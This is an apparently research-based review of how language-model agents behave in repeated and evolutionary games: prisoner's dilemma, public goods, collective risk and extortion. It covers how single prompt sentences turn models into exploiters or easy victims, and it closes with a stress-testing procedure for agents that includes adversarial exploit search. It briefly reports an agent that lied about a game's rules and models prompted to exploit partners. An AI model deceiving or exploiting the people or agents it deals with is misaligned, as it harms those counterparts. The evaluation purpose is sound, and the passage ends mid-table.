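A determined exploiter would be harder to keep out than these aggressors, which pick one of 25 programs at random, so selection never isolates the best one. Telling a model to be hostile also doesn't make it good at exploitation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code, and those told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

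The closest thing to a single-newcomer test with live models comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which uses a group game. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. The study tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, two at a time, with every possible split of the six seats between them. It then used the payoffs to calculate which models would spread if agents imitated higher earners and newcomers arrived one at a time.

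In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. Members of a group succeed or fail together, so whoever contributes less ends up with more than the others. As with extortioners, selection in a very small population favours doing better than one's partners, even when everyone is worse off as a result. In a population of 30, with groups formed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. In the larger population, fair contributors can also gain from being in groups that succeed.

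### Live models among classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments in which models chose each move live. The main tournaments, reported in July 2025, began with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and a "Bayesian" player that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. The prompt included the stopping probability and an instruction to maximise total score.

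Each tournament had five phases. Between phases, the researchers divided each strategy's average score per move by the mean for all strategies, squared that ratio, and multiplied the strategy's number of copies by the result. They then rounded to whole copies and adjusted the total back to 24. The table shows the final populations for the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Stopping probability | Gemini copies | GPT-4o mini copies | Most common at the end |
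|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian player (7) |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | 3 | 2 | Bayesian player and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | All strategies equal (2 each) |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |

At stopping probabilities of 10% and 25%, both models nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they responded differently to exploitation. At 10%, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time right after being exploited, and Gemini 3.4%. At 25%, GPT-4o mini became slightly more forgiving and Gemini less so.

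When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the average match lasts only 1.33 rounds, too short for the threat of retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini adapted to the short game and cooperated in 2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out after two phases. By the end, only Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat remained. Neither cooperates first, so selection left nearly every player earning 1 point per round, less than before.

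The two models' average scores in this tournament were close, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, which Payne and Alloui-Cros find intriguing. The likely reason is that GPT-4o mini played only in the first two phases, when cooperators remained, while Gemini's average also includes the later phases, when it mostly faced other defectors.

A separate tournament with a 10% stopping probability added Claude 3 Haiku. It started with four copies each of the three models, the Bayesian player and a random player. Gemini and the Bayesian player finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude cooperated 63% of the time after being exploited, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude's forgiveness did it little harm here, probably because the models rarely defected and the random player soon died out.

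The researchers ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little. They also describe a 25% stopping probability as a "sweet spot" for stability, but rounding may explain much of that stability. A strategy with two copies gains a third copy only if it scores about 12% above the mean, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller differences leave the population unchanged, however long they last.

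None of the ten classic strategies was an extortioner or an unconditional defector. In the 75% condition, Gemini came close to unconditional defection, and two copies were enough for it to take over most of the population. But in a game that short, selection would favour defectors over reciprocators too.

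## Large groups, imitation and enforceable agreements

Two 2026 studies put language models under selection and got almost opposite results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy whichever AI assistants earn more, up from 12 agents in the earlier Moran experiments. In groups of 64, the users ended up close to the worst outcome the games allow. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the more successful of six models displace the others, and average payoffs rose almost to the level of full cooperation. What a cooperator can do about a defector in each game explains much of the difference.

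### Five hundred users who copy success

Willis and colleagues used three group games of 20 rounds. After each round, players see how many others cooperated but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the collective-risk game, each player again keeps or contributes a unit. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2 units.
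- In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, lightly or heavily. The stock regrows fully if everyone harvests lightly, but one round of heavy harvesting by everyone destroys it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into programs. For every game, each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one. A simulated user chooses a model and an attitude and receives one of the matching programs at random. In each generation, users play four games in random groups, compare their payoff with that of one other user, and may switch to that user's model and attitude. The chance of switching is 50% when the two payoffs are equal and rises to 73% when the user has the lowest possible payoff and the other has the highest. Random changes keep reintroducing combinations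 of model and attitude that have died out.

The table shows the average state after 2,000 generations. On the welfare scale, 0% is the worst total payoff a group can get and 100% is the best.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
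| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Without selection, about half the users would have the collective attitude, so selection worked against it in five of the six cases. In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%, so the 23% there is not a sign of partial cooperation. A group with no contributors scores above zero because the worst outcome is a group that falls one contributor short.

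In large groups, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies did best in the public goods game, with 65% of users, and in the collective-risk game, with 80%. Claude's selfish strategies led the common-pool game in these groups with 38%. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies took 84% of the common-pool users, split almost evenly between selfish and collective. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, Gemini's selfish strategies alone took 87%, and welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's strategies, even the selfish ones, preserve a small group's stock quite well. But a group of 64 using only Gemini's collective strategies reached just half or so of the possible welfare, while Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size.

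Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups for two reasons. First, free-riding gains more. In the public goods game, a contributed unit returns 2/n to the contributor in a group of n, so free-riding gains 0.5 units per round in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Second, retaliation becomes less precise. The most typical of Gemini's collective programs keeps contributing in a group of 64 as long as at least 32 of the other 63 players contributed in the previous round. Up to 31 free riders could therefore exploit 33 users of this program indefinitely, earning 2.03 units per round while the contributors earn 1.03. If the program retaliates, it withholds its unit from the other contributors as well as from the free riders.

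Willis and colleagues checked whether these results depend on how users copy one another. Letting everyone play 16 games per generation instead of 4 changed little. With selection a quarter as strong, welfare in groups of 64 was still only 19% to 26%.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, where two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one gains at the other's expense.

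The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game. The examples below use their prisoner's dilemma, in which players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns 0.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with a stopping probability of 0.2, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see what the new partner did recently. A fuller version adds what that partner's own partners had done.
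- **Mediation.** Players may hand their move to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting.
- **Contract.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1.

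The next table gives average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Even mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
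| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, if games with repetition or reputation are likely enough to continue. It is also still an equilibrium for everyone to defect. The large differences in the middle column therefore reflect how well the models used each mechanism.

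For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a rule and the players voted, so one sound proposal was often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which made mediation less effective until selection made such models rarer. Both mechanisms depend on enforcement, which the experimenters' software supplied. Agents that meet in an open market would first need someone to hold the money or carry out the mediator's moves.

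Reputation helped least, partly because the models responded to it oddly. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. A player who punishes a defector has that defection added to its own record, so the next partner may punish that player. The fuller version of the record shows whom the player was punishing, which should help, but the models did worse with it. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis also defected at least half the time in the first round, before anyone had a reputation.

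### Why selection pulled in opposite directions

Selection spreads the strategies that earn the most under the rules. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection lowered the average payoff in CoopEval, as it did in Willis and colleagues' large groups. Repetition between two players changes which strategy earns more. In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, two reciprocators earn an average of 10 points each per game, while a defector who meets one of them earns only 7. In an anonymous group of 64, players cannot impose that loss on an individual defector.

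But group size can't be the whole explanation. A contributed unit returns half a unit to the contributor both in CoopEval's three-player public goods game and in Willis and colleagues' groups of four. Under repetition, payoffs after selection in the three-player game must have been close to the maximum, since the average over all four CoopEval games was 0.992. The groups of four reached only 65%.

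The competitors also differed. Half of the combinations in Willis and colleagues' simulation had instructions to be selfish, and mutation kept reintroducing them. Their programs could use the fact that the game had 20 rounds, and the selfish ones almost always defected in the last round. CoopEval's six models played for their own points, but they had no instructions to exploit anyone and couldn't predict when a repeated game would end.

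Replicator dynamics can only change the shares of strategies already present. CoopEval's selection started with equal shares of the six models and added no extortioner, no dedicated defector and no mutation. The 0.99 therefore shows that the more cooperative combinations of these models outcompete the less cooperative ones, but not that the winners would keep out a defector, which depends on whether they retaliate.

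Population size and group size have separate effects, which can be opposite. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 users and varied the group size. Small groups helped cooperation because users with the collective attitude sometimes ended up together by chance. If half the users are collective, each has a one in eight chance of being in an all-collective group when groups have four members, and practically no chance when they have 64. All-collective groups earn more than others, so their members' choices spread.

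Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk study kept groups at six players and varied the population size. When the population was a single group, selection favoured the lowest contributor, and at a 90% risk of catastrophe groups met their target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection favoured the fair-share model at moderate and high risk. They also cite a June 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups.

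### What one bad partner can do

Neither of the two main studies placed a single exploiter in an established group. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishery, and used it for an early test of this kind. A greedy newcomer joined the group without having seen its history, and so didn't know its norms. Inequality rose, and in some cases cooperation collapsed. The groups were already fragile. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each one as five copies of one model. Even in groups this small, the best of the 2024 models kept the resource alive in fewer than 54% of runs.

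A newcomer that contributes almost its full share can still make a group fail. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because nearly every player contributed exactly its fair share. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. When it replaced one of the six Gemini players, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than they needed to, so they could make up for the same shortfall.

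The models' steady contributions were largely habit. Four of the five gave about the same amount at every positive level of risk, and four gave even when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice paid more but kept contributing as before. With five scripted partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B gave about 30 of its 40 units, 12 of them after the target was out of reach. Grok 4.20 gave about 31, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude gave about 8 each.

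One published set of matches pits language models against ZD extortioners. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against the four programs from the German student experiment, two extortionate and two generous. The three reasoning models cooperated on average 29 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, close to the students' difference of 33 points. The difference ranged from 53 points for Qwen3-8B to 2 for Olmo-3-7B. Against the extortioners, most of the reasoning models' games ended up near mutual defection, where both sides earn about 1 point per round. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, barely distinguished between the programs, and Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

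These reasoning models mostly didn't give in, but their refusal doesn't look like bargaining. In one reasoning trace, Qwen assumed the opponent would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and therefore defected. That calculation is right for a single round but ignores any effect of Qwen's choice on the opponent's next move.

Jung and colleagues then reminded the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous programs and its cooperation with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points. It kept cooperating with the generous programs, but its cooperation with the extortioners still collapsed. A player who fully understood the game and cared only about its score would have cooperated with both. The models tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones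 may find the higher-scoring reply that these missed.

An adversary that adapts would be harder still. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) describes two factions whose written instructions evolve against each other, one under pressure to cooperate and the other to defect. After 30 generations, the two scored almost the same. When the researchers scored the factions independently, no real conflict developed until they rewarded one faction for outscoring the other. A tester who evolves an exploiter therefore has to make sure that the exploiter gains from exploitation.

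### Habits that pass between generations

In the studies so far, users or models spread unchanged, but agents can also learn from successful predecessors and change what they learn. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with a donor game, in which one player gives up some units and another receives twice as many. Twelve agents play 12 rounds and never meet the same partner in both roles, so they can't repay each other directly. Donors see what the recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The top-scoring half survives, and six new agents write strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

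Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, showed no reliable increase among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell among GPT-4o agents. The Claude societies succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that success depends on a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

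It is also unclear how much of the rise came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so cooperation might have grown even if survival had been random. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design can't rule this out, so they added a control without selection to their own market experiment. Every society also consisted of a single model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a less generous model could invade.

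The donor game and CoopEval produced conflicting results on whether more reputation information helps. In the donor game, Claude's cooperation grew less when donors saw only the recipient's last donation than when they saw a longer chain of reputation information, whereas CoopEval's models did worse with the longer chain. The difference could arise because agents in the donor game could refine their use of the information over generations, or because they could give partial amounts.

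Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to take away twice as much from a recipient. Claude's societies ended up richer with this option than without it, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters, about one in 1,700. The threat of punishment may have been enough to produce the gain, or the difference may be chance. Gemini's societies punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer than without the option.

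The payoffs attached to punishment can determine which strategies spread. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight Llama 3 70B agents share restaurant bills, where ordering the expensive meal exploits the others. Each agent followed an assigned strategy and could switch to one that earned a higher payoff. When the prompt gave no figures for punishment, agents who defect until someone punishes them took over. When punishment reduced the punished agent's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, cooperators who punish took over. The researchers ran each of the six conditions once and supplied the strategies themselves, so the result is better evidence about the incentives than about Llama.

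Committed cooperators can also influence others without punishing anyone. Jung and colleagues put two agents instructed to keep cooperating in a group with three that had no such instructions. Compared with a society without committed cooperators, the three cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but less if they were either of the two instruction-tuned models. Conversation might help more. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent trained to cooperate could spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking to them in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma.

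Who meets whom also affects cooperation, though the evidence is mixed. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) found that fixed connections between agents did not stabilize cooperation. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, by contrast, cooperation among 50 GPT-4o agents lasted through 100 generations of copying and mutation on every network. Cooperation was highest on networks where a few agents had many links and most had few. It fluctuated sharply when every agent was connected to every other, the arrangement closest to the well-mixed populations of evolutionary theory. Populations whose strategies were prompted in English kept a balanced mix, those prompted in French were the most volatile, and those prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection.

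## Whether these games measure the agent or the prompt

In one of the simulated populations, switching the prompt from English to Hindi changed which strategies spread. Results like this support a sceptical view of all the experiments described so far. A language model has no strategy until someone writes a prompt, and different prompts produce different strategies. A model that resists extortion in a test may therefore give in when a user prompts it differently.

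The choice of game adds to the doubt, because the models' training data includes much of what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma over the decades. A model that recognises the game may repeat a textbook answer, which is weak evidence of how it would treat a supplier who keeps delivering late. If both objections hold, the extortion and invasion tests measure only the effects of the prompt and of what the model has read about the game, and their results would not carry over to a deployed agent.

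### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the sceptic. They added one of nine sentences to their neutral prompt and elicited each model's strategy again. The table gives the closest known strategy in each case, though some matches are loose.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift or Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
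| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
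| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay lose-shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
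| "Be a saint" | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

These sentences can move a model from one end of the extortion ranking to the other. In the earlier calculations, the chi = 3 extortioner averaged 2.91 points per round against Forgiver, the strategy Claude played under the neutral prompt. It would average 3.73 against a Claude told to be a saint and 1 against a Claude told to exploit.

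Adding any of the four altruistic sentences to the prompt also makes every model easier to invade. All five models then always cooperated after mutual defection, so a defector gets them to cooperate in at least half of all rounds. It averages at least 3 points, as much as the models' copies earn from each other. Even GPT-4o, whose grim trigger had kept defectors out completely, can be invaded once the prompt mentions fairness.

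The effect of "Maximize your own number of points" is the strangest, because the neutral prompt already said that the model's reward was its total number of points. The sentence hardly changes the goal, yet it made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, which is a poor way to earn points. Against the five strategies that the models gave under the neutral prompt, always defecting averages 2.38 points per round in a long game, while steady cooperation earns 3. The three models seem to have taken the sentence as a hint to be selfish without working out what would serve their own interest, so their defection reflects the models as well as the prompt.

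### Changes that shouldn't matter

A defender of the tests can accept most of that table, because an agent told to exploit its partner should behave differently. It is harder to explain why behaviour changes when the instructions mean the same thing. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximising persona in plain prose, in a bullet list and in a table. Against a script that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest gap possible, since defecting against the script earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The model must therefore have defected in practically every round with the table and in practically none with the prose.

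When two copies of the same model played each other, the format changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by similar amounts, more than 75 percentage points each. It changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate by 36 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 1. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation. Changing the layout of the past moves usually shifted the rate by less than 10 points.

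The size of the payoffs should matter even less. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the units but not the incentives, so a player who cares only about points should play the same way. *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five languages. In the first version of the study, from January 2026, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games. The payoffs were penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, and each prompt gave the model a cooperative or selfish personality.

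To find out which strategies the models were using, the researchers trained a classifier in three steps:

1. They simulated 10,000 ten-round games in which a player using always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift met a random opponent. In some of the games, 5% of moves were errors.
2. They trained several programs to name the player's strategy from the record of play. The best, a neural network that reads the rounds in order, was right 98.4% of the time on new simulated games with errors.
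3. They applied it to the language models' games and kept the roughly 90% of records that it labelled with high confidence.

The labels are less certain than the classifier's accuracy suggests. It can assign only four strategies, so it would mislabel an extortioner or a Forgiver player as one of those four. When the researchers added a fifth strategy, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.78. If two players cooperate for all ten rounds, their record fits three of the four strategies equally well.

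As the stakes grew, always defect became less common, and always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift became more common. According to the first version, always defect roughly halved, but its chi-square statistic is too small for that and implies a fall of at most about 11 percentage points. The share of records given an unconditional label (always cooperate or always defect) was also higher in Arabic and Chinese, at about 60%, than in French, at 45%.

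In a revised version, five newer models played 12,000 games at ten payoff scales. Changing the scale alone moved a model's cooperation rate by as much as 64 percentage points. Cooperation rose in some models and fell in others, and most of the change came at scales of 1 or below. When the payoffs were fractions of a point, several models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may handle small decimals differently from whole numbers, but their experiment can't separate this from other explanations. The comparison between languages is weaker than the one between scales, because two of the five translations called the payoffs penalties but still told the model to maximise its reward.

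The first version presented the decline in defection as what theory predicts. For the revision, the researchers calculated the prediction by simulating selection among the four strategies in a population of 100. When they multiplied the payoffs, always defect became more common, because players in such a model copy higher earners more readily when the payoff differences are larger. The language models, taken together, defected less. A tester therefore can't use a selection model to predict how a language model will respond to higher stakes. The result doesn't refute the evolutionary theory, since nothing in the experiment was under selection.

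The revised study also found that all five models' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, which would make them slow to retaliate. But the analysis appears to combine games with cooperative and selfish personalities. A mixture of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors would produce the same pattern, even though neither type bases its moves on its previous ones.

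Changes in incentives, by contrast, had the expected effect in *FAIRGAME* (2025), whose software Huynh and colleagues used. The models were more selfish under harsher payoffs and more cooperative under milder ones.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's experiment but almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. The experiments differed in the number of rounds and the stated goal, and other treatments show the effect of each. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't by itself mean that neither result is informative about Claude.

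| Experiment | Rounds | Goal stated in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | Ten, announced | None in the published example | Four Claude models cooperated 69–72% of the time |
| Pal and colleagues | "Several" | None beyond the scoring rule | All five models cooperated with cooperators |
| Pal and colleagues | One | None beyond the scoring rule | All but Llama mostly or always defected |
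| Pal and colleagues | "Several" | Maximise own points | Three of five almost always defected |
| Tewolde and colleagues | One | Maximise own points | About 10% cooperation |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 80% chance of another | Maximise own points | About 77% cooperation |

The last two rows are the best evidence because they have the same models and goal. In this prisoner's dilemma, the players' average payoff equals 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. It rose from 1.10 to 1.77 when the game was repeated, so cooperation rose from 10% to 77%. Most of the 10% came from GPT-4o, the oldest model. In Pal and colleagues' third row, models also defect in a single round when nobody tells them to maximise anything. The number of rounds can therefore explain most of the apparent conflict, and its effect is in the direction that theory predicts.

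The fourth row shows that the goal still matters in some repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues gave a similar instruction without the same effect, perhaps because their prompt added that the other player would see each move and might respond to it. Most of their models also reasoned before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses an even more explicit prompt, which states a 99% chance of another round and tells the model to maximise its payoff "in the long run rather than only the current-round payoff". Nobody seems to have compared these wordings on one model, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the reminder that the other player may respond or from the reasoning.

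### How much is recall

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that an observer can't distinguish behaviour that emerges in a game from behaviour the model learned in training. One check is to ask the model to name the type of game and predict how it will end.

Experimenters usually try to keep models from recalling the game by disguising the options, as Affonso did with neutral letters, but models can still recognize it from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues called the options A0 and A1 and never named the game, yet Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning, "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma." The researchers suspect that the models did better in this game than in the other three because it is simple or so common in training data.

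A cover story hides the game better, but it adds its own associations. When aggressors started in the majority, for example, the story prompts of Willis and colleagues made them much less successful with GPT-4o's strategies but slightly more successful with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In a master's thesis, *Prompt Sensitivity to Context in LLM Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Nanni had GPT-4o-mini discuss each move with an adviser played by a second agent. The model cooperated 30% of the time as a prisoner consulting a lawyer, 35% as a businessman and 40% as a player in a plain strategic game. These differences are small compared with the effect of telling a model to exploit.

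Nanni also reordered the payoffs so that, in a single round, cooperating scored higher whatever the other player did. This is a better check than new labels because a model that repeats the usual answer will get it wrong.

Recall can't explain everything the models do, since most of Pal and colleagues' models cooperated in a known last round, where textbook game theory predicts defection. An extortioner also earns just as much from Claude playing Forgiver whether Claude remembered the strategy or worked it out itself. The more serious worry is that a deployed model, with no payoff table in its prompt, won't recognise the game and will behave differently.

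### Testing the prompt as well

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Affonso's models cooperated at widely different rates when given identical wording. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation rate better than the model's size or generation did. However, much of the company effect comes from Anthropic's models. When Affonso compared the models' written reasoning, models from different companies were on average 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same company. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio fell to 1.0, which means the company made no difference.

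Differences between models can also reverse when the prompt changes. Under Pal and colleagues' neutral prompt, Claude was more forgiving than GPT-5. When the models were told to maximise their points, Claude almost always defected, while GPT-5 still cooperated with cooperators. A ranking from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of which model is safer to deploy.

The more useful reply to the sceptic is to make the prompt part of the test. A buyer would want to know how easily one sentence turns an agent into an exploiter or a victim. When DeepSeek V3.2 plays its own copy, the format of its persona doesn't affect how it plays, and this is as much a property of the model as its cooperation rate.

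Ye and colleagues propose checking each claim against two kinds of change. Some changes alter the situation, such as the length of the game, and a different result shows where the claim applies. Others, such as turning prose into a list, should make no difference, and if they do, the result depends on how the experimenter wrote the prompt. Payoff scale is especially useful for the second kind of check because, in theory, changing it should have no effect at all.

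This only partly answers the first objection. Nobody can try every prompt, and a model that passes with twenty wordings may fail with a twenty-first. But a company that deploys an agent usually writes most of its prompt, and can test that prompt and close variations.

### What two moves leave out

Real agents can usually talk, choose whom to deal with and find out who the other side is, and one side often has more power. Varying the prompt doesn't add these features to the game.

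In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) added a conversation between the players before each move. Four small open models, each taking on 20 personas, played 15 rounds with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. The payoffs were the usual ones, with "split" for cooperate and "steal" for defect. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11%. Talk of friendship tended to go with splitting, and talk of money or vengeance with stealing.

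Two of the four models split in every round of most sessions, but the experiment had no version of the game without conversation, so conversation may not have caused the cooperation. The experiment also had no player whose aim was to exploit the other. Piche and colleagues' coin game did have one, and it used the conversation to lie about the rules.

Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games added a limited form of identity, but the software assigned partners at random, so nobody could avoid a known defector. Letting players choose partners could hurt an exploiter, because victims could leave, but it could also help one. Some of the human players who could replace their partners used that power to extort those partners.

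The trust game in the same study is unequal in a different way. If the second player cooperates, the first earns 10 points by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so it has no reason to defect. But if the first player cooperates, the second can raise its own payoff from 10 to 20 by defecting, which leaves the first with nothing. In the version with changing partners, the models were slightly hesitant to cooperate in the first round. Neither player could set the terms or walk away, whereas a large buyer dealing with a small supplier can do both.

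## How to run the tests on an agent

Repeated games leave out much of what deployed agents can do, but they take little compute to run, and a tester can calculate many of the expected results in advance. The procedure below starts with the steps that need the least compute, and the tester uses their results to decide what to look for in the more demanding ones.

1. Infer the agent's strategy by asking for its move after every possible recent history. Live games may never reach some of those situations.
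2. Calculate its payoffs against defectors, extortioners and the best possible opponent. This takes no further questions and identifies the matches worth playing.
3. Play those matches live, because the agent may use more of the record than the inferred strategy does.
4. Add errors, which reveal whether cooperation recovers after an accident.
5. Let an adversary search for the best exploit, since a list of known exploiters may not include it.
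6. Test whether rare invaders can spread among the agent's copies.

### Inferring the strategy

With 50 answers per case, as in Pal and colleagues' experiment, testing the agent's responses to one round of history takes 250 questions, and testing two rounds takes 1,050. The longer test is worth running because if the agent responds differently to two histories with the same last round, a one-round strategy doesn't fully describe its behavior. The questions should use the agent's real prompt, with some variations, and allow as much reasoning as the agent would do in deployment.

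Counting moves in old game logs is a poor substitute for testing the agent directly. Pal and colleagues point out that if a model saw the whole record of a game, its cooperation rates after CC, CD, DC and DD are summary statistics, not a memory-one strategy. Fontana and colleagues scored how closely models' moves matched known strategies, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a trained classifier to do the same. Both methods only find the closest strategy on a list, so payoffs calculated from that strategy may be wrong for the model.

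### What fifty answers can establish

An agent that defects in all 50 answers may still cooperate occasionally. If it cooperated 5.8% of the time, it would defect 50 times in a row with probability 0.942^50, or 5%. As a rule of thumb, when none of n answers is cooperative, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers, all defections.

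Whether this matters depends on how close the strategy is to a threshold. GPT-4o never cooperated after being exploited or after mutual defection. Even if both true rates were 5.8%, always defect would average only 1.23 points per round against it, far below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver strategy is exactly on the boundary, and its 50 answers per case are consistent with all three of these possibilities:

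| Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Defector's average | Rare defectors in a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
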